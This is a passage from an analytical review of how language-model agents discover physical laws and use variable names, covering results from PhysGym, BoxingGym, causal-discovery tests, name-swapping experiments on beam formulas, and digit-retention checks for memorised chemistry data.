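Problem 409 shows how this can happen. It asks for the density of electric charge σ at distance r from the centre of a flat disk of radius a. With ε₀ for the electric constant and E₀ for the field near the centre, the answer is

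σ = 2ε₀E₀a / √(a² − r²)

At L3, where the agents saw these symbols without descriptions, Flash, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed. Each proposed ε₀E₀ times some function of a/r. Chen and colleagues think that the variable names probably biased the models towards this form, and they present the case as one where names got in the way of learning from observations. But dividing the top and bottom of the true formula by a gives

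σ = 2ε₀E₀ / √(1 − (r/a)²)

which has exactly the form that the agents proposed. If the names suggested it, they helped, because the agent then had to find a function of one ratio instead of four separate variables.

The wrong formulas themselves suggest a better explanation. The table compares their values of σ/(ε₀E₀) with the true ones.

| r/a | True law | Flash | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
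| 0 | 2.000 | 1.789 | 2.000 | 1.933 |
| 1/4 | 2.066 | 2.066 | 2.071 | 2.059 |
| 1/3 | 2.121 | 2.150 | 2.159 | 2.121 |
| 1/2 | 2.309 | 2.309 | 2.496 | 2.309 |
| 0.7 | 2.801 | 2.487 | 3.277 | 2.811 |
| 0.9 | 4.588 | 2.653 | 4.588 | 5.319 |

Flash's formula is exactly right at ratios of 1/4 and 1/2 and wrong elsewhere. Pro's is exactly right at 1/3 and 1/2, and o4-mini's matches the true law at zero, about 0.225 and 0.9. A curve with two adjustable constants can usually be fitted to any two points, so the agents probably measured at very few ratios, even though each took between 20 and 35 readings. Readings that change only ε₀, E₀ or the overall size of the disk add no information about the shape of the curve. Flash could have found its mistake with one reading at a ratio of 0.9, where its formula is 42% too low.

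According to *Explore, Then Commit* (2026), an agent searching for scientific laws can waste measurements on similar inputs, or fit a familiar equation before it has established what the output depends on.

The reported errors could also have misled readers about how accurate the formulas were. The mean squared error for Flash and o4-mini was below 10⁻¹⁷, but σ itself was tiny if the agents used the real value of ε₀, 8.85 × 10⁻¹². At a field of 100 volts per metre, a formula that always returned zero would then have a mean squared error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ near the centre of the disk. A relative error would avoid this problem.

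At L4, Flash's formula after 16 readings was 2·var_3/√(var_3² − 1). This is the true law when the other three variables all equal 1, so Flash had evidently kept them at 1 while it varied the radius. When Chen and colleagues let it continue to 26 readings, it found the whole formula. Pro needed only 14. Neutral names may have encouraged the agents to use simple values and change one variable at a time. That would be a disadvantage of meaningful names, separate from a bias towards a/r. However, this evidence comes from only one problem, and Chen and colleagues don't report giving Flash the same extra readings at L3.

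A formula can also predict well without explaining much. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics and grades their predictions and explanations separately. GPT-5.5 quickly made excellent predictions by using flexible equations, while Claude Opus 4.7 explained the strangest worlds more accurately by refining its ideas.

### A rotating tube with equal charges

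Flash and o4-mini solved Problem 716, the rotating tube with the charged ball, only at L3 and L4. Chen and colleagues conclude that the context and descriptions made agents worse at it. But both rejected answers they print come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those answers can't explain why Flash and o4-mini failed. The grader probably rejected Pro's L2 answer, 3.0072·√(|kqQ|/(mL³)), only for its rounded constant or its absolute-value bars.

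Pro made a clearer mistake at L1, where it gave a constant of exactly 3, which is 0.24% too low. PhysGym's readings contain no noise, so any single reading is enough to rule this out. With k = 8 × 10⁹, both charges at 10⁻⁶, a mass of 0.01 and a length of 0.1, the simulator should return 85.06, while Pro's formula gives 84.85. Pro submitted this formula when it had the full text, but matched the data when it had less.

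Chen and colleagues print five of Pro's experiments and criticise them for using realistic values, such as charges of a millionth of a coulomb. Realistic values ruined the mirror experiments, but they do little harm here because the formula is a product of powers, so doubling the mass has the same proportional effect on a marble as on a truck.

A more serious weakness of the five experiments is that the two charges, q and Q, are equal in all of them. The charges have the same units, so the agent needs experiments to find out whether the formula contains qQ, q² or Q², and these are all equal when q equals Q. An experiment with Q four times as large as q would have separated qQ from q² by a factor of two in the rotation speed. Unless Pro had tried unequal charges earlier in the run, it took the product from Coulomb's law and never tested it. The product was correct, so the final formula doesn't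 show whether Pro tested it. If the force had depended on the charges differently, the same five experiments could have agreed perfectly with the wrong law.

### Scoring the experiments themselves

All three problems suggest that the number of experiments is a poor measure of their quality. *PhysMent* (2026) had seven frontier models experiment in 105 scenes in a physics simulator. Allowing more rounds did not reliably improve accuracy, and some models did worse.

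*BoxingGym* scores each experiment by its expected information gain:

EIG(d) = E[ H(θ) − H(θ | y, d) ]

Here d is the experiment, y is its outcome and θ is whatever the agent doesn't yet know. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, here in bits, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose an agent considers two laws for the mirror equally likely, the true one and β₁ = β₀, so its uncertainty is one bit. The agent learns nothing from an experiment with one joule and a one-kilogram mirror, because both laws predict the same reading. It gains the full bit from an experiment with 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules and a mirror at rest, because the true law predicts 0.60 and the other predicts 0.

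For each experiment, *BoxingGym* compares this gain with the best of 100 randomly chosen experiments. GPT-4o came closest to the best and also predicted well in several domains. Qwen-32B chose less informative experiments but still made good predictions in some domains, so choosing experiments and using their results are at least partly separate skills. The benchmark calculates the score as if the agent knew the form of the true model and lacked only its parameters, so an agent that doesn't yet know the form may have good reason to run an experiment that scores badly.

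After ten experiments, the agents in *BoxingGym* often predicted better without background information than with it. In one task, an agent with background information assumed that a signal faded symmetrically around the origin, and it kept this assumption despite further readings that should have led it to revise it. The agents in *PhysGym*, by contrast, did much better with the full text. The two results are compatible, because *PhysGym*'s text contains enough information to derive the formula, while *BoxingGym*'s domain descriptions may only suggest the kind of pattern to expect.

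A simpler measure is how often an agent changes just one variable. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) had models find short formulas in variables called A, B, C and so on. Without guidance or examples, the models changed just one variable in only 21.63% of the analysed experiments. With instructions for each stage of the inquiry, this share rose to 91.64%, and the share of problems Llama-3.3-70B solved rose from 12.6% to 24.7%. The guided agents also got feedback from a checker on whether a formula was correct. The checker alone raised Llama's score only to 13.2%, but it accounted for all of GPT-4o's improvement from 16.1% to 19.5%. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the low scores are weak evidence about current agents.

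Changing one variable at a time isn't always the best strategy. To test whether the charge on the disk depends only on r/a, an agent should double both r and a and see whether the reading stays the same. Under the rubric used by Knežević and colleagues, that experiment would count as non-strategic. They also found that models often repeated an earlier formula, in up to 44% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B. They suggest that this may be confirmation bias, but repeating a formula is reasonable if the new readings still agree with it.

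### Finding causes among random names

More recent models still have trouble with controlled experiments. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a set of variables with random names and asked which ones directly affect an outcome. The agents had a budget for observations and experiments. Suppose X raises Z, and Z raises the outcome Y. Changing X will then change Y even if X has no direct effect on Y, so the agent has to hold Z fixed while changing X to test for a direct effect. In PhysGym the agent sets every input in every experiment, but in *Causal Discovery Bench* it must decide which variables to hold fixed.

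Liu and colleagues always used random names, so their results show how agents experiment without help from names but can't measure the effect of masking. In the tasks with linear effects, 94.4% of the errors that the researchers could trace arose before the agent had made a comparison that could settle the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually found the right causes when it received well-controlled data, which also suggests that the main difficulty was getting such data.

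Part of that difficulty is in the analysis, though. In 80% of the linear runs with stored observations, the agent had already collected enough data to identify the causes statistically, but it never did the calculation. Giving the agent basic statistical tools at the normal budget helped more than giving it a budget 125 times as large without tools. The larger budget raised the share of completely correct answers from 17% to 78%, mainly because the agent tested more variables. Even then, it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of runs, but when effects were nonlinear, larger budgets did lead to more controlled experiments.

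Given a written five-step procedure, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of runs. Three other models ran such experiments without being told to. Of these, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in 100% of runs, but the other two did so in only 60% and 53%, so running controlled experiments did not guarantee a correct answer. The two weakest models gathered enough evidence to settle only 2% and 5% of the candidate causes, yet they named exactly the right set in 13% and 33% of runs. The variable names were random, so these models could not have recalled the answers and must have relied on correlations, assumptions or luck.

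## What variable names tell a model

Ma and colleagues supplied the data themselves, rather than letting the models choose experiments, to isolate the effect of names. Names helped the models a great deal when examples were scarce, but only when each name was on the right column. When the examples contradicted the names, some models kept following the names long after there was enough data to show that they were misleading.

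### Twenty tables with different labels

The study tests five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) on 20 datasets from nine fields. The datasets cover topics such as the strength of beams, the solubility of drugs, the size of milk teeth and the number of passengers on buses. Each prompt contains up to 100 example rows, each with several input values (the features) and the value to predict (the target). The prompt then gives the features of a new row, and the model replies with a single number, without first writing out any reasoning.

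Memorized data probably explains little of the results. Six of the datasets came out after the training cutoffs of all five models, although three of them contain bike-share and bus records from services that had published similar data for years. Another eleven came from the researchers or their collaborators and had never been public.

The measure of success is R², which compares the model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

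R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect model scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0. Ma and colleagues ran the same rows with different labels. The table shows the results with five examples.

| Version | What the prompt shows | Gain in median R² over anonymised |
|---|---|---|
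| Correct names | Every value with its true name | 0.343 |
| Rescaled values | True names, but a hidden factor multiplies each column | 0.234 |
| Shuffled names | The table's own feature names, each on the wrong column; the target keeps its name | 0.046 |
| Cross-domain names | Feature and target names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

When anonymised prompts left out the feature names and gave the target a generic label, the models' median R² with five examples was 0.003, about as good as guessing the average. Correct names raised the median to 0.346 and helped in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. They helped least on a drug-solubility dataset whose columns are technical molecular descriptors, because those names give little information about the subject.

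Shuffled prompts did about as well as prompts that named only the target, so feature names contributed almost nothing when they were on the wrong columns. Names from another field didn't help either. The difference in matched runs was only −0.010, which chance could easily produce, although these names look slightly harmful in the table. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) saw the same thing with older models in *Learning vs Retrieval*. When they relabelled "smoker status" as "married" in a table of insurance costs, the models did no better than with anonymous columns.

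The rescaled version tests whether names help by suggesting how large a number should be. Someone who reads "tooth diameter" expects a few millimetres. Multiplying the column by a hidden factor (between 5 and 31.6, or the inverse of such a number) makes that expectation useless but doesn't change which features push the target up or down. Rescaling removed about a third of the benefit of names. Some of that loss may come from confusion, since the rescaled numbers don't fit any unit the prompt still states.

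The benefit also shrinks as examples accumulate.

| Examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median R², anonymised | −13.4 | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Median R², correct names | −0.335 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.745 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Gain from names | 13.1 | 0.343 | 0.236 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0.040 |

Giving a model the variable names improved its predictions roughly as much as doubling the number of examples. A model with names and 50 examples did slightly better than one with 100 examples and no names. Names alone were not enough, as the first column shows. With no examples, the models did worse than guessing the average. Five examples without names were not enough either, but when models had both, their predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in the target.

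### Neutral names, wrong names and overlapping names

A model can do badly with shuffled names because it has lost useful information or because the wrong names mislead it. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, separate the two:

correct − shuffled = (correct − neutral) + (neutral − shuffled)

The difference in score between correct and shuffled names is the benefit of correct names over neutral ones plus the harm done by wrong names. The harm can account for the whole difference. Sheem and colleagues tested TabLLM, a language model that reads table rows as text, on a credit dataset. Correct names beat shuffled ones by 0.066 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they did not beat neutral names (−0.003). An evaluator who had only run the shuffled version might have concluded that the names gave the model useful knowledge. This mistake seems common. Of 18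 published claims that such knowledge improves predictions, only one rested on a comparison that clearly isolated the benefit.

By this standard, Ma and colleagues' shuffled names did little harm overall, since prompts with them scored slightly above the anonymised prompts. But the anonymised prompts are also flawed, because they drop the labels completely, which changes the prompt's format as well as its meaning. Ma and colleagues therefore built a second format in which every column has a code such as x1, and a separate list defines each code, either with its real name or as "input variable 1". In this format, real names raised median R² by 0.305, almost as much as before.

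That figure is larger than the gain on a typical dataset. The dataset with the median score may change when names are added, so the difference between the two medians can exceed most of the individual gains. When Ma and colleagues compared matched runs in the second format, the median gain was only 0.089.

The second format also replaces words in the cells, such as "male" and "female", with codes. Nine of the datasets contain such words. Restoring the feature names raised R² by 0.274, and then restoring these words raised it by another 0.214. Renaming the columns but leaving words in the cells therefore hides only part of the description.

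#### Why the effects don't add up

Ma and colleagues also gave or withheld the feature names and the target name separately. The table shows the median R² with five examples.

| | Target unnamed | Target named |
|---|---|---|
| Features unnamed | 0.003 | 0.066 |
| Features named | 0.337 | 0.346 |

The feature names alone add 0.334, and the target name alone adds 0.063. If these effects were independent, all the names together would give 0.400. They give 0.346, because the target name adds only 0.009 once the features have names. The two sets of names probably convey overlapping information. A reader who sees columns for the width, depth and steel content of a beam can already guess that the target is some kind of strength or load.

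As with PhysGym's ladder, the order in which information is restored matters. An evaluator who restores the target name first would credit it with 0.063, while one who restores it last would credit it with 0.009. The size of the overlap is uncertain. It was 0.035 in matched runs, and when Ma and colleagues allowed for a different choice of datasets, the range of plausible values included zero.

#### What the models wrote

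In a separate run, the models could reason in writing before answering. Ma and colleagues deleted every word in the models' writing that already appeared in the prompt and counted the remaining technical terms. As they added names, the count rose from 1.0 to 13.2 terms per answer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.6 to 17.2 for Qwen3.5, and accuracy rose too. For structural engineering, the terms the models introduced included "stiffness" and "failure". This suggests that the names led the models to draw on knowledge of the field, although what a model writes may not reflect how it computes a number when it answers directly.

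The anonymised prompts did not hide the field completely. Even without names, a program trained to guess the field from the written reasoning assigned the correct field a median probability of about 0.4, compared with 0.11 by chance.

### A beam as wide as it is deep

In a real table, the names and the numbers describe the same relation, so a good prediction doesn't show which of them the model used. Ma and colleagues separated them with 25 textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. One describes how far a beam sags under a load at its middle:

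sag = C / (width × depth³)

C depends on the load, the length and the material, and the prompt doesn't give it. Depth matters much more than width, which is why builders lay planks on edge to carry weight. The next table compares the true law with one that swaps width and depth, using C = 10⁸ and lengths in millimetres.

| Width | Depth | Sag, true law | Sag, swapped law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
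| 150 | 150 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

The model sees five examples like the first three rows, where width always equals depth. Both laws give the same numbers there, so no amount of analysis can show which input matters more. The test questions are like the last two rows, where the laws differ by a factor of four. Only the names can tell the model which law to use. (In the previous section, Gemini 2.5 Pro created the same ambiguity for itself when it kept the two charges equal in five of its experiments.)

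Three versions of the prompt differ only in how they describe the two inputs. The original version names them correctly, the swapped version exchanges the names, and the anonymous version calls them "first geometric dimension" and "second geometric dimension". All three still say that the problem is about a beam, so this test hides what the inputs mean but not the context.

To measure which law a model follows, Ma and colleagues ask for a prediction at (u, v) and another at (v, u), and compute a relation score:

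T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

Here f is the true law and ŷ the prediction. For the beam, f(100, 200)/f(200, 100) is 1/4. Predictions of 0.125 and 0.500 for these two inputs, respectively, score +1, and swapping them scores −1. Equal predictions score 0, and predictions of 0.2 and 0.4 score +0.5.

For the beam, the median score was +0.95 with the correct names, 0.00 with anonymous ones and −0.82 with swapped ones. The sign of the median flipped in all 25 tasks, although the numbers in the prompts had not changed. The effect was less reliable in individual pairs of runs, where the score moved in the expected direction in 92.1% of pairs and changed from positive to negative in 68.6%.

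The relation score depends only on the ratio of the predictions, so predictions of 2 and 8 would also score +1, despite being 16 times too large. Ma and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted values with those the names implied. Gemini 3 Flash was typically within 0.7%, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 was off by 56.2%.

These results show that variable names can determine a model's prediction. They don't show whether the model recalls the beam formula or works it out from knowledge of how materials bend, since it would pass either way.

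### Examples that contradict the names

In 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues then replaced some or all of the five examples with ones that follow the swapped law. For example, a beam 120 mm wide and 180 mm deep would sag by 0.32 mm instead of the 0.14 mm the true law predicts. With anonymous inputs, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 when all five examples contradicted the true law, so the models could infer the new relation from the data. With the correct names, it fell from +0.89 only as far as −0.24.

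The prior weight expresses how much the names held the prediction back:

prior weight = (T_named − T_anonymous) / (1 − T_anonymous)

The prior weight is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the examples completely. When all five examples contradict the names, the pooled scores give a prior weight of (−0.24 + 0.86)/(1 + 0.86), or 0.33. The average over one to five contradicting examples was 0.43.

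The prior weight varied greatly between tasks. In one task, soil strength equals cohesion plus a fraction of the pressure on the soil. The median prediction exactly matched the relationship the names implied, even when all five examples contradicted it, which gives a prior weight of 1.00. Without names, the same five examples produced a score of −0.97, so the examples were clear enough to learn from, but the models did not use them when the names were present.

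#### The Bayesian observer

To describe the shift from names to examples, Ma and colleagues fitted a simple Bayesian observer, which uses the curve from the first section, π = σ(a − kb). Here π is the probability of the true law after k contradicting examples, and a and b are again the strength of the prior and the weight of one example. The observer mixes the two laws on a logarithmic scale:

log ŷ(u, v) = π · log f(u, v) + (1 − π) · log f(v, u)

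Substituting this into the relation score gives T = 2π − 1, which can be compared directly with the observed scores.

A longer experiment used 20 examples, of which 0 to 20 contradicted the names. The next table shows the fitted values for each model, with the prior weight from the five-example experiment. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many contradicting examples make the two laws equally likely, calculated by dividing the logarithm of the prior odds by the logarithm of the odds factor.

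| Model | Prior weight | Prior probability of the true law | Odds factor per contradicting example | Examples needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 | about 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 | about 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 | about 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 | fit too poor |

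As a test, Ma and colleagues fitted the observer to prompts with at most five contradicting examples and used it to predict the results for 8, 12, 16 and 20. For four models, the predicted and observed prior weights had correlations of 0.870 to 0.997. These correlations are weak evidence, because each rests on four points and almost any two falling curves would be closely correlated. Stronger evidence is that, for the same four models, the predicted relation scores with names were off by 0.10 or less when averaged across tasks. On individual tasks, however, the typical error was between 0.26 and 0.58 on a scale from −1 to +1.

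For DeepSeek-V3.2, the correlation was −0.799, and its scores fell 0.40 further than predicted. Each contradicting example also affected it about 2.2 times as much with names as without, which breaks the assumption that names change only the prior. The goodness-of-fit test from the first section did not detect this misfit (P = 0.15), so passing it is weak evidence for the other four.

Even where the curve fits, the models update much more slowly than the data justify. The examples contain no noise, so a single contradicting beam rules out the true law. No value of C fits both that beam and the ones with equal sides, while the swapped law fits them all. A reasoner who trusted the readings would switch after one such beam. The models aren't told that the readings are exact, and one strange value could be a mistake, but that is a poor reason to keep the true law after six contradicting beams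 that agree with each other.

Other studies disagree about how well language models follow Bayes' rule. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models updated roughly correctly on biased coin flips and that their errors came mainly from poor priors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) covers a wider range of problems and reports that models generally violate the rule.

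#### Examples that agree with the known law

In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 problems from five sciences that it could solve with a standard formula. They then added ten examples generated by the same formula. The share of answers that the model derived from the formula fell by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the field. In economics, accuracy dropped from 88.3% to 72.7%. In one problem, the model derived the right answer of 1,481.5 without examples, but with them it drew a straight line between the two nearest and got 1,544.8.

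Ma and colleagues consider this consistent with Bayesian updating, because the prior contributes less as examples accumulate. That explains why a prior might stop being useful, but not why accuracy would fall. Examples that agree with a law should make a Bayesian reasoner more confident in it. GPT-5.2 seems instead to have switched from applying the law to interpolating between nearby examples. In geoscience, where it often applied the formula with the wrong conventions, the examples raised accuracy from 55.3% to 68.7%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is using a law or interpolating.

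### What a strong prior means for discovery

A strong prior is useful when the data leave a question open and the familiar law is right. Given 20 examples in which width and depth were equal, or the equivalent in other tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were off by 17% and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 46%. Most problems in applied science are of this kind, so an engineer would want a model with a strong prior about beams.

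The same prior hurts when the familiar law is wrong. Ma and colleagues point out that new observations in science are often scarce and inconsistent with established knowledge, and that a model with a strong prior may ignore them. They suggest using models with a smaller prior weight where such inconsistencies are likely.

A low prior weight alone does not make a model suitable for discovery, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest prior weight, but it also responded least to contradicting examples when there were no variable names. GPT-5.2 had a stronger prior than Qwen3.5 but needed fewer contradicting examples to reach even odds, because it gave each one more weight. An evaluator choosing a model for discovery needs to know both how strongly it favors the familiar law and how much it learns from each example. Measuring the second requires an anonymous version of the same task.

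Some resistance to data that contradict what the variable names suggest is also sensible. If a table shows that a beam's width matters more than its depth, the most likely explanation is that somebody mixed up the columns, and a careful scientist would check the labels before claiming a new law of mechanics. But a model asked to predict the next row should follow the data either way, since mislabelled columns and a new law lead to the same prediction.

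The models in these tests had to answer immediately, without tools or a chance to calculate. An agent that can write out its reasoning and fit both laws to the data might notice the contradiction after one example.

### Anonymised dynamical systems

The loss from hiding names can be much larger when a model has to produce the equation itself. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 63 systems of differential equations, which describe how quantities such as populations or chemical concentrations change over time. Qwen3-32B proposed equations for supplied data over 100 rounds, and in each round it saw its best equation so far and that equation's error.

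With the original names, the error became extremely small after a few rounds, and the model recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly. Abhyankar and colleagues then replaced the names with labels such as x₀ and x₁ and removed all technical terms. The normalised squared error now stalled at around 10⁻⁴, which means predictions were off by roughly 1%, the square root of that figure. The model still fitted the data fairly well, but usually with the wrong equation, and it recovered only two systems.

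Abhyankar and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of memorisation. Many of the systems are famous, so recall probably played a part. But a model can also use names legitimately, to derive equations that were not in its training data. Given the names "predators" and "prey", it can infer that encounters depend on both populations and try a term that multiplies them.

In this test, as in those of Ma and colleagues, the model works with the data it is given and runs no experiments. In Knežević and colleagues' work, the agents choose their own inputs, and meaningful names influenced both how they explored and which formulas they proposed. One of the formulas, m·g·h, gives potential energy, but the paper labels it gravitational force. If the agents saw that label, a correct understanding of physics would have led them to the wrong answer.

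*LLM-ACES* also presents a method that gathers new data. The language model suggests which mathematical operations to try, a separate program fits the equations, and the method observes the system from a starting point where the candidate equations disagree most. With the names still hidden and the same Qwen model, it recovered the right form, ignoring exact coefficients, for 69.2% of the equations on average. That measure may be more lenient than the count of exact recoveries, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the anonymised problems were solvable.

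In a smaller test on 30 systems, the complete method recovered 26. It recovered 23 when Abhyankar and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple selection rule, and 23 when they chose the starting points at random. With one run per system, a difference of three could be luck.

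## How models recognise problems that have been masked

Masking removes words, but a model may still recognise a problem from the numbers and structure that remain, which is called re-identification. In the earlier examples, a reading of 6.28 suggests 2π and therefore a pendulum, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld from its rules even when every name was a random string. The number of variables can also reveal a problem, as can a range of values (a column that runs from 0 to 14 may well be pH). A model that re-identifies a problem can use what it already knows about it, possibly including the answer, and an evaluator who trusts the mask will wrongly conclude that the model learned from the data.

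The masked score alone can't show this, so Busch and colleagues, whose chemistry experiments appeared in the first section, tested their masks on numbers that the models had clearly memorised. Hiding the name of the quantity did almost nothing to stop the models from recognising the numbers.

### Six levels of blinding

The study tests three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Its three datasets give the solubility of 1,128 compounds in water, the lipophilicity of 4,200 compounds (how much more readily they dissolve in an oily solvent than in water) and, in the QM7 dataset, the atomisation energy of 6,834 small molecules (the energy that holds their atoms together). Each model receives molecules as SMILES strings, a standard way of writing structures as text, in which ethanol is CCO and benzene is c1ccccc1. In the blinding experiments, a model is given 1,000 molecules with their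 values and then predicts the value for a new one.

Busch and colleagues combine three changes. They replace the name of the property with "molecular property" or "sample property". They multiply the target values by −1 and rescale them to run from 0 to 100. They also swap each symbol in the SMILES strings for an arbitrary one, using the same substitutions throughout, so CCO might become QQ7. The symbols stay in order, which preserves the branches and rings.

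| Level | Name of the property | Target values | Molecule strings | What the model should still be able to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown | Original | Original | Stored values, knowledge of the property, general chemistry, patterns in the examples |
| 2 | Shown | Transformed | Original | Knowledge of the property, general chemistry, patterns |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | Original | General chemistry, patterns, possibly stored values |
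| 4 | "Molecular property" | Transformed | Original | General chemistry, patterns |
| 5 | "Sample property" | Original | Swapped | Patterns, possibly stored values |
| 6 | "Sample property" | Transformed | Swapped | Patterns |

The last column gives the design's intention. In practice, some models could use more than that.

### Counting matching digits

To detect recall, Busch and colleagues count how many digits of an answer are right. Let m₁ be the number of answers with the correct first significant digit, m₂ the number with the first two correct, and m₃ the number with the first three correct. The share of matches that survive to the next digit is the retention:

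R₂₁ = m₂/m₁ and R₃₂ = m₃/m₂

A model that has memorised a value will get its next digit right nearly every time, while a model that can only estimate the value's rough size will be right about one time in ten, by luck. The exact chance level is Σp², summed over the ten digits, where p is the share of values that have a given digit in that position. If all ten digits are equally common, this is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. In QM7, some second digits are more common than others, which raises the chance level to 13.1%.

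A good estimate can produce a high R₂₁ without any recall, so it helps to look at both ratios. Suppose the true value is 342 and a model's estimates are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 335 to 349, never off by much more than 2%. The first digit is always right, and the second is right in 10 of the 15 estimates, so R₂₁ is 67%. Only one of those 10 also has the right third digit, so R₃₂ is 10%, the same as chance.

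A detector that finds nothing may be insensitive, so the study includes known and unseen material as controls. The known material is 41 atomic weights and 45 boiling points from Wikipedia. The unseen material is measurements of antiviral potency from 2025, released after the models' training data ended. The table shows results pooled over all nine models when they had no examples to learn from.

| Data | Median correlation with true values | R₂₁ | R₃₂ | First three digits right |
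|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights (known) | 1.00 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Boiling points (known) | 0.88 | 81.7% | 83.8% | 42.2% |
| Antiviral potency (unseen) | 0.37 | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.13% |
| Solubility | 0.78 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 0.33% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 11.6% | 11.0% | 0.33% |
| QM7 | 0.01 | 17.8% | 7.6% | 0.16% |

Results on all three benchmarks look like those on the unseen data, which is the basis for the first section's finding that the models showed no sign of reproducing stored values. The R₂₁ of 17.8% for QM7 comes almost entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the effect disappears at the third digit, where true recall would persist. Even for solubility, which the models predicted well, the later digits matched about as often as expected by chance. The test can't exclude vaguer memories, however, because a model that remembers a compound as "nearly insoluble" would get a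 better correlation without matching more digits.

### Masking numbers that the models know

Busch and colleagues then applied the six levels to the known material. For the boiling points, each model saw 30 compounds with their values and had to give the values of the other 15. They rotated the compounds so that each one was tested, and ran everything ten times.

| Level | Boiling points, R₂₁ | Boiling points, first three digits right | Atomic weights, R₂₁ |
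|---|---|---|---|
| 1: name shown | 87% | 61.1% | 100% |
| 2: name shown, values transformed | 52% | 10.2% | 77% |
| 3: name hidden | 83% | 51.4% | 100% |
| 4: name hidden, values transformed | 27% | 2.1% | 31% |
| 5: name hidden, strings swapped | 18% | 0.4% | – |
| 6: everything changed | 13% | 0.3% | – |

(The atomic weights have no results for levels 5 and 6. Each element occurs only once, so a swapped symbol would leave the model with nothing to learn from.)

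Hiding the name lowered retention only from 87% to 83%. This is unsurprising, because anyone who knows some chemistry will recognise 100 next to water and 78.4 next to ethanol as boiling points in degrees Celsius. The clear exception was GPT-5 nano, one of the weakest models, whose retention fell from 66% to 11%.

Transforming the values works better, but a model can undo it. Suppose a list of boiling points runs from −100 to 300 degrees, so that the transformation turns a boiling point T into 75 − T/4. Water appears as 50 and ethanol as 55.4. A model that remembers their true boiling points, 100 and 78.4 degrees, can calculate that a drop of 21.6 degrees adds 5.4, which gives it the slope and then the whole formula. For acetone, it can recall 56.1 degrees, convert that and answer 61.0. Two remembered compounds are enough, and the models had 30 to work with.

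Some models did something like this. Gemini 2.5 Flash's retention was still 79% at level 2 and 56% at level 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 74% and 30%. GPT-5 mini's retention fell to zero at level 2. Busch and colleagues conclude that the transformation protects only against weaker models. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's retention at level 2 was only 31%, lower than the 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lightest of the Gemini models.

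Low retention at levels 2, 4 and 6 is also ambiguous, because a model has to recall the value and then convert it accurately to match the digits. If it recalls the right boiling point but estimates the slope slightly wrong, the later digits will be wrong even though the answer came from memory. Level 5 gives clearer evidence because it leaves the values unchanged. Pooled retention there was 18% (95% confidence interval 10% to 27%), which is compatible with chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 27%, was the only model significantly above chance at level 5, and no model was significantly above chance at level 6.

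Only the masking levels that disguised the molecules themselves reduced recall to about chance, and with just 45 compounds, the test could have missed a small amount of remaining recall. Swapping symbols is a simple substitution cipher, which is easy to break when some symbols are much more common than others, as carbon is in organic molecules. All nine models date from 2025, and a stronger model might decode the strings.

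To make the values harder to recover, Busch and colleagues also tried a wave. If u is a value's position between the lowest (0) and the highest (1), the model sees

50 · (sin(4πu) + 1)

The wave goes up and down twice, so up to four different true values, or five at the midline, give the same disguised value. Even perfectly recalled solubilities would have a correlation of only about 0.19 with the disguised values. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached correlations between 0.63 and 0.75 at the three transformed levels, while a program that averages the most similar molecules reached 0.49. This is good evidence that the models learned from the examples, but they hadn't memorised the solubility data, so it doesn't show that a wave prevents recall of known values. A model that remembered enough true values could plot them against the disguised ones and see the curve.

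### What blinding did to the predictions

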